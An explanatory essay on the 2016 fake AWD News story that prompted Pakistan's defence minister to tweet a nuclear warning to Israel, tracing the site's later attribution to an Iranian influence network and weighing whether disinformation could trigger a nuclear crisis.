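# The 2016 fake news story that drew a nuclear warning to Israel from Pakistan's defence minister

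## What happened in December 2016

In December 2016 Khawaja Muhammad Asif, then Pakistan's defence minister, publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. He was responding to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat, which a website called AWD News (short for Another Western Dawn) had invented. Israel's defence ministry denied the threat on Twitter within a day, and newspapers in many countries covered the exchange over Christmas. Writers on nuclear risk have since cited the incident as a case of disinformation reaching a senior official in a nuclear-armed state.

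### Israel, Pakistan and their nuclear weapons

AWD News set its story in the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011. By 2016 an American-led coalition was fighting the jihadist group Islamic State, also called Daesh, in Syria, and several governments were openly discussing sending soldiers. In February 2016 Saudi Arabia said it was ready to send ground forces if the coalition decided to use them, and the United Arab Emirates followed within days, as DW reported in *UAE ready to send ground forces to Syria* (2016). A report that another Muslim country was about to send troops would not have looked outlandish.

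Pakistan and Israel have never had diplomatic relations. Pakistan voted against the United Nations plan to partition Palestine in 1947, does not recognise Israel, and marks its passports as not valid for travel there. The two governments have sometimes passed messages through their missions in Ankara and Istanbul, and in the 1980s both helped the Afghan fighters who opposed the Soviet army. Israel also reportedly planned to bomb Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta in the 1980s, but dropped the idea when India would not cooperate. This history may have made an Israeli threat sound less absurd in Islamabad than elsewhere, though that is a guess about why Asif believed it.

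Pakistan carried out its first nuclear test in 1998. At the time of the tweet, analysts estimated that it had about 120 nuclear weapons and the world's fastest-growing stockpile, according to Taipei Times. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but neither confirms nor denies it, a policy known as nuclear ambiguity. It has never publicly threatened to use them, according to *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* in The Times of Israel. An Israeli minister who openly promised a nuclear attack would have broken with decades of policy.

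In 2016, the authority to order a Pakistani nuclear strike lay with the National Command Authority, which Pakistan's National Security Council had set up in February 2000. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes it in its entry *National Command Authority (NCA)* as the country's highest decision-making authority on nuclear and missile policy. The president first chaired it, then later handed the chair to the prime minister. NTI lists its core members as including the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, interior and finance, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, the heads of the army, navy and air force, and the director of the Strategic Plans Division, which carries out the authority's decisions. The defence minister therefore had a seat but could not order a strike by himself. Even together, the civilian members may have had less influence than the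 list suggests. NTI cites a judgement by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that in a war or military crisis "the military would probably prevail".

Pakistan has changed the top of this structure since Asif's tweet. In November 2025, a constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, made the army chief also Chief of the Defence Forces, and created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command. Under Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan*, the prime minister appoints that commander from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. General Aamer Raza got the job in July 2026, The Express Tribune reported in *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026). In December 2025, Asia News Network reported in *Pakistan President appoints Field Marshal Munir as country's first chief of defence forces* that the law governing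 the National Command Authority still needed amending to fit the new posts.

### The story, the tweet and the replies

AWD News published its story on Tuesday 20 December. In the headline, an "Israeli Defense Minister" warned that "If Pakistan send ground troops into Syria on any pretext", Israel would "destroy this country with a nuclear attack". The text survives in a repost on baluch.us, *Israeli Defense Minister*. In the story, Tariq Fatemi, a Pakistani minister of state for foreign affairs, offers troops for the coalition against Islamic State. Moshe Ya'alon, who had left Israel's defence ministry in May, replies with the nuclear threat. The story then discusses the trouble that Pakistan's Syria policy could cause its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif.

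Whoever wrote the piece made up little of the wording. Fatemi's complaint about "the slow pace" of confronting Daesh came from Anwar Gargash, an Emirati minister, who made it in February 2016 when he announced that his own country was ready to send troops. The Reuters report of his remarks, which The Express Tribune ran as *UAE says ready to send ground troops to Syria* (2016), has a stray four-dot ellipsis in the middle of the quotation, and AWD News printed the same four dots. Ya'alon's words came from May 2013, when he was defence minister and Russia was planning to deliver anti-aircraft missiles to the Syrian government. He told reporters that "if, by misfortune, they arrive in Syria, we will know what to do", a remark Naharnet carried in *Israel 'Will Know What to Do' over Russia Missiles*. AWD News replaced the missiles with Pakistani soldiers and added the nuclear attack at the end.

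Asif responded three days later, late on Friday 23 December. "Israeli def min threatens nuclear retaliation presuming pak role in Syria against Daesh," he wrote, adding, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too AH". Several newspapers left out the "AH". He did not name AWD News, so reporters at first wrote only that he appeared to be reacting to its story. The word "presuming" suggests that he believed the Israeli threat was real but thought Israel had only assumed the Pakistani deployment.

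Newspapers called the tweet a threat or a warning, and Egypt Independent went further with the headline *Duped by fake news story, Pakistani minister threatens nuclear war with Israel*. Asif did not threaten a first strike. Taipei Times probably gave the fairest reading, that he was threatening nuclear retaliation for an Israeli nuclear attack. This was still nuclear signalling, meaning words or actions by which a state reminds others that it could use nuclear weapons. It is less clear how far he was speaking for the state. The New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear threat*, called the account his official one, while The Express Tribune's *Defence minister falls for dumb internet hoax* (2016) called it his personal account. Either way, an Israeli official reading the post would have seen the serving defence minister's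 name.

Israel's defence ministry replied on Saturday 24 December, less than a day after the tweet, with two posts in English addressed to Asif's account. The first read, "The statement attributed to fmr Def Min Yaalon re Pakistan was never said." In the second, the ministry added that "reports referred to by the Pakistani Def Min are entirely false".

The phrase "totally fictitious" spread further than the wording of the ministry's English tweets. The Associated Press attributed it to the ministry in a report that CBS News ran as *Fake news sets off Twitter confrontation between Pakistan and Israel*. The Guardian's *Fake news story prompts Pakistan to issue nuclear warning to Israel* (2016), which credited the Associated Press, used the same phrase directly above an embedded tweet that did not contain it. The phrase is most likely a translation of a third post by the ministry, in Hebrew,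 which a Jerusalem Post reporter said called the report completely fictitious. The meaning is the same in both languages, but quotations from the English tweets should use "never said" and "entirely false".

Asif did not reply to the ministry. Late on Sunday 25 December he posted again: "Our nuclear prgrm is only a deterrence to protect our freedom." He continued, "We desire to coexist in peace", both in the region and beyond it. The news agency JTA called this an "apparent acknowledgement" of Israel's denial. But the full text, embedded in St. Louis Jewish Light's *Fake news report leads to Pakistan nuclear threat against Israel* (2016), ends with "@nytimes", the New York Times's Twitter handle, so Asif seems to have addressed it to the newspaper and not to Israel. The newspaper had published its account of the affair the day before. Asif was softening his position, and he may well have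 had Israel's denial in mind, but he did not mention the denial or the false story, or concede a mistake.

### Coverage and consequences

By then the story was mainly about fake news rather than Syria. The American presidential election had made fake news a subject of daily coverage, and on 4 December a man had fired a gun in a Washington pizzeria while investigating an invented child-abuse ring. Facebook announced on 15 December that it would start labelling false stories. The Pakistani defence minister's nuclear warning fitted this coverage, and the New York Times opened its report on the warning with the pizzeria shooting.

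Much of the coverage mocked Asif, and a good deal of the mockery was Pakistani. Taipei Times reported that Nusrat Javeed, a prominent television journalist, said the nuclear programme was "too serious a business to be left to Twitter-addicted politicians". The Express Tribune put "dumb internet hoax" in a headline, and two Pakistani diplomats, one serving and one retired, criticised Asif for not consulting anyone. One Twitter user told him, in capitals, to check his source next time. A few people defended him. A reader commenting under The Express Tribune's first report, *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* (2016), thought he had said the right thing whether or not the story was fake.

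Published counts of how widely the tweet spread differ by a factor of five, mostly because of timing. A copy of the New York Times report on the blog Pukhtunkhwa Times gives nearly 400 reposts as of Saturday 24 December. Geo News (2016), a Pakistani broadcaster, counted over 2,000 on Sunday, along with almost 1,500 likes. The Express Tribune still reported "more than 400" on Monday, but its article follows the New York Times closely elsewhere and seems to have taken the number from it. The tweet seems to have had a few hundred reposts on the first day and roughly two thousand by the second. Many of these came after the press had reported on the tweet, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people believed Israel had made a threat.

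It is unclear whether Asif ever deleted the tweet. Sam Meyer writes in *Fake News, Real Consequences*, a report published by NTI, that he did, but gives no date or source, and no independent confirmation has turned up. The Jerusalem Post found the tweet still on Asif's page after the ministry had replied, and Geo News was counting its retweets on 25 December, so he did not delete it quickly, though he may have done so later. Searches about the deletion are now likely to turn up a separate incident from April 2026, when Asif, again defence minister, removed a post calling Israel "a curse for humanity" hours before Pakistan was to host talks between the United States and Iran. The Week covered that removal in *Did Israeli reaction prompt Pakistani Defence Minister Khawaja Asif to pull his X post?* (2026).

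No military or diplomatic step by either government is on the public record, and all known communication between the two states over those three days took place on Twitter. Nobody reported troop movements, a change in the readiness of nuclear forces, a formal protest or a meeting of the National Command Authority. Neither country had an ambassador in the other to recall. A week later Rick Fulker of the German broadcaster DW wrote in *Fake news lowlights of the year* (2017) that the crisis had "remained without consequence", and Meyer described it as "smoothed over". Governments keep the alert status of nuclear forces secret, so either side could have taken precautions without the public knowing.

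Asif spoke about the affair again in 2018, after he had left the government. "It was a learning experience," he told Reuters for its special report *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*, adding that anyone could now make fake news. He came close to admitting that the AWD News story had fooled him, which reporters in 2016 could only infer. He had not known that the website was part of an Iranian operation until Reuters contacted him.

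## Who ran the website that published the story

In December 2016 journalists could show that AWD News was unreliable, but they could not identify who ran it. The Guardian called it a fake news site, citing a fact-checking organisation. Hoax sites funded by advertising had profited from that year's American election, and a reader might reasonably have assumed AWD News was another. Nobody publicly linked it to Iran for almost two years. After another two years, the United States government named the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, as its operator.

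### The first links to Iran

The trail to the website's operators began with six other websites, which the American cybersecurity firm FireEye described in *Suspected Iranian Influence Operation* (2018). FireEye found that outlets such as Liberty Front Press, US Journal and The British Left were hiding where they came from. The email address used to register Liberty Front Press also appeared in advertisements for website designers in Tehran. Twitter accounts that gave their location as California or Texas had phone numbers with Iran's country code, and some accounts went quiet on Thursdays and Fridays, the Iranian weekend.

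FireEye had moderate confidence that the operators were Iranian. It was not more confident because people who run influence operations try to pass for ordinary users, and it acknowledged that it could not see which individuals or organisations were involved. It traced the activity back to "at least 2017", after the Pakistan story, and did not mention AWD News.

Reuters reporters then traced the content of the six sites to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an online agency that gave Tehran as its headquarters and supplied articles, cartoons and video for other sites to reuse. Some of this material was Iranian state propaganda that didn't name its source. For instance, Stubbs and Bing found in *Iran-based political influence operation* (2018) that Liberty Front Press had credited IUVM with an article about Syrian army advances that came from two stories by Fars, an Iranian news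 agency. They also reported that IUVM's press site was registered with the same email address as two sites already identified as Iranian.

Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, went further in *#TrollTracker* (2018). They judged IUVM to be "regime-linked, not merely sympathetic", partly because it repeated the Iranian Supreme Leader's phrase "global arrogance". The phrase was weak evidence of state control, since a zealous supporter in Tehran could also have borrowed it.

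On 17 October 2018, Twitter released more than a million tweets from 770 accounts that it thought might belong to an Iranian state operation. The first article to publicly identify AWD News as Iranian appears to be ThinkProgress' *Fake Iranian news site provoked Pakistan’s nuclear threat against Israel*, published the same day. Lee Foster, a FireEye analyst, told the American news site that AWD News was "part of the same operation" that his firm had exposed in August.

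ThinkProgress did not give Foster's reasons, but Twitter's archive offered some support. Accounts in the archive had shared links to awdnews.com nearly 330,000 times, according to The National's *Iranian trolling operation blamed for nuclear spat*. ASPI, an Australian think tank that studied a larger set of Iranian accounts, found that they linked to AWD News more than any other site, and that five of the ten most shared links went to its French edition. Heavy promotion does not prove ownership, because fake accounts also share links to genuine newspapers, but it is hard to see why else they would have promoted such an obscure site so heavily.

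Reuters published its own investigation on 30 November 2018, connecting more than 70 sites in 16 languages to IUVM. Some carried IUVM's material, some had shared registration details with it, such as an address or phone number, and 21 did both. Reuters did not specify which kind of link applied to AWD News. Twenty-two of the sites shared a phone number that did not work, and one shared address was a youth hostel in Berlin whose staff had never heard of the sites. Only 17 of 71 sites had ever listed an Iranian location or number. Reuters had built on research by the Israeli firm ClearSky, whose *Global Iranian Disinformation Operation* counted at least 98 fake outlets.

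Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the sites. Facebook also found no ties to the government when it traced 82 pages, groups and accounts to Iran in October, according to a later instalment of DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* series. A Twitter spokeswoman told Reuters that "clear attribution is very difficult".

AWD News was a minor outlet even within this network. It published in English, French, Spanish and German and had about 12,000 unique visitors a month in late 2018, compared with almost 150,000 for a site called Sudan Today. But it had fooled officials before. Reuters found that a European department of the World Health Organization had tweeted one of its stories in August 2015. The department's secretary said that whoever ran the account had not known about the Iranian campaign.

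Asif heard of the Iranian connection only from Reuters. He could probably have found out sooner, because The Express Tribune had carried ThinkProgress's story in October, about six weeks before Reuters published its own.

Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, published more technical evidence in May 2019 in *Burned After Reading*. The report examined Endless Mayfly, the group's name for an operation that built copies of newspaper websites such as The Guardian's and Haaretz's, published false articles on them and deleted the articles once they had spread. Among the sites that repeated these articles, AWD News came second with 36 references, behind IUVM's press site with 57. Those two and six others in the top ten shared registration details or IP addresses, the numerical addresses of the machines that host websites. Citizen Lab concluded that one actor might control all eight.

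Citizen Lab had "moderate confidence" that an Iranian or Iran-aligned operator ran Endless Mayfly, but it found no technical overlap between that operation and the sites that repeated the operation's articles, including AWD News. The methods were similar, though. Nearly half of Endless Mayfly's 135 fake articles set governments against each other, often with invented remarks by officials, and at least one mixed a genuine quotation with a false one, much as the AWD News story did.

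Citizen Lab also considered whether someone had built Endless Mayfly to frame Iran. It thought this unlikely, because the operation had run for years without exposure and could have hurt Iran's rivals in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to AWD News, which was online for at least three years before anyone blamed Iran for it.

### The American case against the IRGC

On 22 October 2020, twelve days before the American presidential election, the US Treasury sanctioned IUVM. In its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Entities for Attempted Election Interference*, it said that the IRGC's Quds Force, which handles operations abroad, owned or controlled IUVM, but it gave no evidence for this. The announcement concerned election interference and did not name AWD News, so it is relevant here only because of the site's ties to IUVM.

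The Justice Department seized awdnews.com and 26 other domains under a warrant of 3 November 2020, a month after seizing 92 others. It said in *United States Seizes 27 Additional Domain Names* (2020) that the IRGC had used the 27 domains unlawfully. American sanctions barred companies from supplying domain names to the IRGC. The department also relied, for awdnews.com and three other sites, on a law that requires agents of foreign governments to register before they try to influence American politics.

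In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Seizure Warrant*, the FBI agent Aaron Stewart listed the connections between awdnews.com and other sites in the network. It shared a registration email address with sachtimes.com and whatsupic.com, which the FBI had seized in October. Records from Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites from attack, showed that one user ID had access to awdnews.com, whatsupic.com and two more sites in the network, and that a second had access to awdnews.com and jamekurdi.com. Stewart also cited FireEye's findings that awdnews.com had used the same IP address as four other sites, and that a Twitter account with an Iranian phone number had promoted its stories.

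The email address and the Cloudflare records are the strongest evidence, because an outsider would not normally have access to either account. The shared IP address is weaker, since hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one machine. For several other domains, Stewart cites logins from Iranian addresses or registrations in Qom, Tehran or Mashhad. He cites neither for awdnews.com, so its link to Iran is indirect, through related sites such as al-ahd.net, which had shared its IP address and had a registration in Qom. Even so, the different kinds of record agree, and together they make a good case that AWD News belonged to a network run from Iran.

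AWD News also described its funding much as American Herald Tribune did, a small match that Stewart, who places both sites in the network, does not remark on. American Herald Tribune said its funding came from "site advertising, individual donors, and private foundations". AWD News claimed "site advertising and individual donors" on its "About" page, as quoted by ThinkProgress.

The public evidence for the IRGC specifically is weaker. Stewart argues that within Iran, only the government or a body it supports would have the resources for so broad a campaign. The FBI had counted well over 1,000 domains, email accounts and social media accounts. Domains are cheap (Stewart gives the yearly charge for a .com name as $7.85), but writing in 16 languages is expensive, so it is reasonable to infer a well-funded organisation. That organisation need not be the IRGC, and some of the clues he cites point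 to state broadcasting instead. Facebook tied one part of the network to Press TV, Iran's English-language channel, and someone logged in to the email account behind American Herald Tribune from an IP range labelled as Press TV's.

Stewart also treats a shared Cloudflare user ID as a major sign of IRGC control, because the IRGC would be unlikely to give an outsider access to several of its sites. This reasoning is persuasive only to readers who already accept that the IRGC runs the campaign.

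The FBI may have had better evidence than this. Parts of the released affidavit are blacked out, including the start of the sentence in which Stewart says that the IRGC, or someone acting for it, operated awdnews.com. In another passage whose opening is blacked out, he says the information about these domains is consistent with what the FBI had learned from open sources, service providers and legal process. This suggests that the missing text describes another source, which nobody outside the government can assess.

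The warrant itself adds little assurance, because a judge can issue one on probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for belief, after hearing only from the government. Stewart writes that he intended "merely" to meet that standard.

The United States was also an adversary of Iran and had a sanctions campaign to promote. The assistant attorney general who commented on the seizures listed them alongside recent seizures of Iranian weapons and fuel. Private researchers had pointed to Iran two years earlier, so the US government probably did not invent the link for political reasons, but the researchers' findings were not fully independent of one another. Facebook began its investigation after a tip from FireEye, Reuters built on FireEye's and ClearSky's work, and Stewart's pages on awdnews.com repeat much of FireEye's reporting. An error by FireEye could therefore have spread to the others.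 The Cloudflare records are the best safeguard against such an error because the FBI obtained them itself.

Iranian officials in Tehran and London did not reply to Reuters in 2018, and emails to IUVM bounced. No later Iranian statement about AWD News has turned up in the public record. IUVM kept operating after the seizures. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that IUVM had used the company's AI models to write and translate long articles for the IUVM Press site. Axios covered the finding in *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024).

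### Who wrote the article, and for whom

If the IRGC controlled AWD News in 2020, it may well have done so in December 2016, but Stewart gives no dates for the shared email address, the IP address or the Cloudflare access. Control of the site also would not identify the author of the Pakistan story, who could have been an IRGC officer, a contractor or a freelancer. Stewart says the IRGC often uses people outside government for its cyber operations. American Herald Tribune paid Americans for articles and republished other people's work, and the FBI believed that some of its contributors may not have known whom they were writing for.

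Stewart mentions the story in three paragraphs that draw on The Guardian and a second news outlet. He uses it to show that AWD News was a fake news site. He does not claim that the IRGC ordered the article or meant Asif to see it. His legal argument concerned American readers, because the foreign agents law applied only if the site was trying to influence Americans.

The choice of outlet does not suggest a plan to reach Pakistanis either. AWD News had no Urdu edition, although other sites in the network published in Urdu, and the domains the FBI seized in October 2020 included ageofpakistan.com. But officials in Islamabad read English, and the subject suited Iran, which was an ally of the Syrian government and had no reason to want Pakistani troops in Syria alongside an American-led coalition. An Iranian editor might have hoped to make such a deployment look dangerous, or just to make Israel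 look reckless, without expecting a minister to respond. In his published remarks to Reuters, Asif did not explain how he came across an article on such an obscure site.

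## Does the episode show that false news could start a nuclear crisis?

Asif's tweet shows that a fabricated story can lead a senior official in a nuclear-armed state to mention its nuclear weapons in public. Analysts usually cite it as evidence that the same mistake at a worse moment could start a nuclear crisis. That may well be true, but most of the evidence for it comes from other cases, and the events of December 2016 also fit the view that the danger is exaggerated.

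### The episode as a warning

Meyer put the argument most plainly, writing that if something similar happened during a diplomatic crisis or a nuclear standoff, "the results could be disastrous". His undated report for NTI cites a Fox News story of 25 September 2017, so he finished it on or after that date. The report does not mention Iran, which suggests that he wrote it before October 2018, when ThinkProgress linked AWD News to an Iranian operation.

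Most of Meyer's report describes how planted stories spread, in four steps. Someone plants a false story in an outlet that looks independent. State-affiliated media pick it up and run several articles on it. Then it spreads to outlets around the world that share the planter's politics or have careless editors. Finally, it becomes part of public debate and keeps coming back, however often experts discredit it. His main example is a report from August 2016 that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. Euractiv, a news site in Brussels, published it, and the Russian state agency Sputnik repeated it in several articles. When Meyer searched Google for "Romania nuclear weapons", the false story came up first, above the denials.

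Meyer does not apply these steps to the Pakistani case, and only the first fits it well. AWD News looked independent and had picked a plausible subject. But no published account describes Iranian state media repeating the story, and most newspapers covered it only after Asif's tweet, when they reported it as fake. The story went from an obscure website to a minister within three days, without Meyer's middle steps. That is arguably more worrying, because no editor had a chance to stop it along the way.

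A few weeks after the Fox News story that Meyer cites, about twenty researchers met in Virginia to discuss how social media might affect a nuclear crisis. Two of them thought the new media environment might muddle the signals that states send each other, shorten the time leaders have to decide and make it easier to inflame calls for war. The meeting's summary, the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), quotes Asif's tweet to illustrate their point. The tweet is a fair example of muddled signals, but it has little to do with the other two effects.

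The Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin and the summary's other writers were more cautious than that use of the tweet suggests. They described the early cases as few and "low on the spectrum of conflict intensity". They also doubted that a leader would read something false and immediately launch a weapon. They argued that false information was more likely to do harm slowly, by shaping what a leader believed about an adversary before a crisis reached its peak. Asif's quick reaction to a single article is a weak example of that.

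A more serious case came in May 2017, when hackers reportedly planted inflammatory remarks attributed to the emir of Qatar on the country's official news agency. Qatar denied the remarks, as Israel had denied Ya'alon's, but neighbouring states cut diplomatic ties and closed their air and land routes. Those states may have been looking for a pretext, but the case still shows that a prompt denial does not always end the matter.

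Kumleben and Woolley (2020) open *Gaming Communication on the Global Stage*, their chapter in a Hoover Institution book also called *Three Tweets to Midnight*, with the Pakistani episode. They say that it ended in "nothing worse than embarrassment for Asif" but that future incidents may end worse. They blame a lack of institutional support, since Asif evidently used Twitter on his own, with nobody checking what he read or repeated.

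Kumleben and Woolley's most useful example comes from Britain. During the 2017 election, Labour Party officials reportedly spent about £5,000 on advertisements meant to be seen by their own leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and his aides, so that he would think the campaign was following his instructions. Kumleben and Woolley argue that a foreign state could easily do the same. Nobody is known to have aimed the AWD News story at Asif, but a state that wanted to fool a particular minister could target him deliberately.

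Lewis (2020), in *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, another chapter of the Hoover book, thinks confidence that senior decision-makers would recognise false news in a nuclear crisis "seems misplaced". People tend to trust information that agrees with what they already believe, and strong partisans do so more, which may make politicians easier to fool than the public. His two case studies concern Russian beliefs about American missile defences and American beliefs about Russian nuclear doctrine, but the argument also applies to Asif, given Pakistan's long hostility to Israel.

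### The case that it proves little

The facts of this episode support a sceptical reading, though no analyst seems to have published one. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, and Pakistan was not about to send troops to Syria. Asif mentioned a capability that everyone knew Pakistan had. Tweeting about it was far from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and he could not have made that decision alone. Israel's quick denial and Asif's softer second post ended the matter without any known military move.

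The Pakistani diplomats' complaint that Asif had consulted nobody supports both readings. The Times of Israel, citing the Financial Times, quotes the serving diplomat as seeing a "double risk", because social media also lets people react without thinking. That is a real weakness, but Asif could skip the consultation only because he was tweeting and not ordering a strike.

Ben O'Loughlin, a politics professor who attended the 2017 meeting, published a sceptical article that November, *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter*. It does not discuss Asif. It compares the worry about social media with the "CNN effect" of the 1990s, the idea that live television pictures would push weak leaders into foreign wars. Researchers largely debunked that idea. In several cases, governments had committed troops weeks before the cameras arrived. O'Loughlin thought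 it unlikely that the speed and chaos of new media had fundamentally changed how leaders make decisions.

O'Loughlin also argued that leaders could use social media to calm a confrontation, because a public offer is quick and credible. The 2016 exchange partly supports this, because both the mistake and the correction appeared on Twitter.

In *Escalation by Tweet*, Williams and Drew (2020) studied how leaders used Twitter in later crises, between 2018 and 2020. They concluded that tweets could give useful insight into a government's thinking but could also cause confusion. They described escalation between states as more like a web than a ladder, because a confrontation can worsen by many routes. According to Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020), Twitter's "speed, informality and openness" made misunderstandings more likely. On King's College London's *Twitter Escalation* page,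 the project advised leaders to stop tweeting during crises.

*Mean Tweets*, the summary of a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, however, argues that social media is less escalatory than the press and think tanks often suggest. Most tweets are "cheap talk", meaning that they cost nothing to send and so carry little weight. People also tend to interpret tweets in line with what they already believe. The summary accepts that a tweet could affect a leader's decisions under some conditions.

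### Whether the tweet was a threat

Some of the disagreement is about what Asif meant. Meyer calls the tweet "a nuclear threat", and Kumleben and Woolley call it a "none-too-subtle" one. If Asif was only promising to retaliate, as the Taipei Times understood him, "threat" is too strong a word. Nuclear-armed states make such promises to deter attacks, and a promise to retaliate is much less alarming than a threat to attack.

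But he did not spell out any condition or link to the article. Someone who had never heard of AWD News would have seen a defence minister bringing up nuclear weapons for no obvious reason. Israeli officials evidently worked out what had happened, because they corrected the story in their English posts and ignored the remark about Pakistan's arsenal. It helped that they knew Israel had made no such threat.

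Later retellings made the exchange sound far more dangerous. Relevant, an American magazine, said that fake news had "sparked threats of a real nuclear war". The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* described Asif as threatening "nuclear war". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, went furthest and wrote that the two countries "had threatened each other of nuclear war". Two specialists, Kumleben and Woolley, wrongly say the invented story was about Pakistani support for Islamic State. In the story, Pakistan offered to fight the group.

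The NDTV sentence is particularly unfortunate because the article also quotes Israel's denial. A reader who remembered only that sentence would believe that Israel had threatened Pakistan, as AWD News had claimed. Meyer's fourth step therefore partly came true, though indirectly.

### Whether calm conditions explain the harmless ending

Meyer's warning assumes that the same mistake would have been more dangerous in a standoff, and there is good reason to believe this. Israel's denial was easy to accept in December 2016 because nothing else suggested an attack was coming. If Israeli forces had been on alert, Pakistani officials would have had less reason to trust the denial, since a government planning an attack would also deny it. Israel, in turn, might have taken the tweet as a sign of military preparations rather than a blunder.

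On the other hand, a crisis puts more people on duty, and leaders who know that a war could turn nuclear may take more care. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is evidence for both views. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned that third-party disinformation, combined with strikes on nuclear-related sites, had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" (quoted in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*). But it also said that both sides "took deliberate steps" to keep the conflict conventional (quoted in Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*).

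A closer comparison came in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were firing missiles at each other. An X account posted a video of Mohsen Rezaei, a member of Iran's National Security Council, with the claim that Pakistan had promised to drop a nuclear bomb on Israel if Israel dropped one on Tehran. Asif, again defence minister, replied on X that Pakistan's nuclear capability was "solely for the defence of our country". The Week's *Will Pakistan launch a nuclear attack on Israel* (2025) reported this as a denial of any such promise, but ThePrint's *‘Pakistan would launch nuclear attack’* noted that he had not addressed the claim directly.

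Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister, was clearer. "No one from the government has made any such statement," he told the Senate, adding that "this is not child's play", according to The Media Line's *Pakistan Denies Rumors of Nuclear Strike Against Israel*. He also called the Rezaei clip fabricated. But he was not entirely reassuring, as he also said that Israel "dare not look at Pakistan" and that the armed forces were "fully alert", according to The Week's *Video clip of Iranian general claiming Pak plans nuclear strike on Israel* (2025).

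Pakistan played down a nuclear rumour in the middle of a war. This is only weak evidence that Asif had learned from 2016, because the new rumour was much easier for him to check. It concerned a promise by his own government, so he could ask a colleague whether it was true, whereas in 2016 he had to judge what a foreign government had said. This time Pakistan knew the truth and could deny the story, as Israel could in 2016. Israel was the country that might have been fooled, and it is unclear how seriously its officials took the claim.

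Another false quotation spread further in August 2026. An anonymous X account based in India claimed that the Iranian commander Ahmad Vahidi had said Iran would pursue nuclear weapons as long as Israel and the United States had them. The claim reportedly reached Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, within hours (Nair, *How An Indian Social Media Post Became A Fake Iran Nuke Claim*), and the American envoy Mike Waltz shared it before deleting his post. Dwivedi (2026) reported in *How A Fake Iran Nuclear Claim Travelled From India To Netanyahu* that Israeli media, American politicians and Fox News also spread it.

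Stephen N R, in *From India to Israel to US*, called this "narrative laundering", in which an unverified claim gains credibility as it passes from one source to the next. This case illustrates Meyer's third step better than Asif's tweet does. Netanyahu had been warning about an Iranian bomb for decades. He may have believed the quotation because it matched his views, as Lewis would predict, or he may have just found it useful.

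Relations between Pakistan and Israel have also worsened. In August 2026, a day after Pakistan signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia and Turkey, Asif called Israel an illegitimate state and urged Muslim countries to form "a united military front" against it (IANS, *Pakistan Defence Minister Khawaja Asif's remarks on Israel 'incendiary, genocidal and reckless'*, 2026). An invented Israeli threat would probably be easier to believe in Islamabad now than in 2016.

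### What one case can say about likelihood

Even if the mistake would have been more dangerous during a standoff, one incident cannot show how likely false news is to start a nuclear crisis. The known cases are those in which somebody reacted in public. Nobody knows how many fabricated threats ministers have read and ignored, or believed without saying so.

To cause a nuclear crisis, a false story would have to reach and convince someone with influence over the weapons. His advisers and intelligence services would then have to fail to stop it, and it would have to lead to a dangerous step before a denial could take effect. Asif's case shows that a story can reach and convince a minister. It does not show whether advisers would have stopped it, since he apparently did not ask any. The outcome of the denial is mildly reassuring.

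Still, the story was so crude that its success is hard to dismiss as a fluke. Its headline contained a grammatical mistake, and it named the wrong Israeli defence minister. If it could fool Pakistan's defence minister, a better fake could presumably fool others.

The safeguards also differ between countries. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone (Dumbacher, 2025, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*). Pakistan gives the decision to a committee, at least on paper. A false story that convinced only the American president could therefore do more damage than one that convinced only a single Pakistani leader.

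Studies that compare several crises are a better guide than any single tweet to how likely false news is to start a nuclear crisis. Freedman and Williams examined state-led information campaigns in four settings, including the 2019 crisis over Kashmir, to see whether social media had been a "game changer" in strategic affairs. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, studied five crises between India and Pakistan and concluded that Cold War logic does not apply to them. Their conclusion is a reason to be cautious about taking reassurance from the American and Soviet record.

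### What AI adds

Prominent recent writing on AI and nuclear danger uses other examples. Dumbacher's article in Foreign Affairs begins with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of an American attack was false. She then discusses deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made audio, images or video of things that did not happen. In one from 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons. Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) to an issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on disinformation uses Russia's false claim in October 2022 that Ukraine planned to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb".

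The AWD News story did not need AI, so it is weak evidence that such deceptions depend on AI. Drollette says that trickery is old, but that fakes are now more realistic and more people can make them at short notice. Greater realism would not have made much difference to Asif, who believed a badly written article. It would matter more to the people he might have asked, since an aide who would dismiss an AWD News article might hesitate over a fake video of the actual Israeli defence minister.

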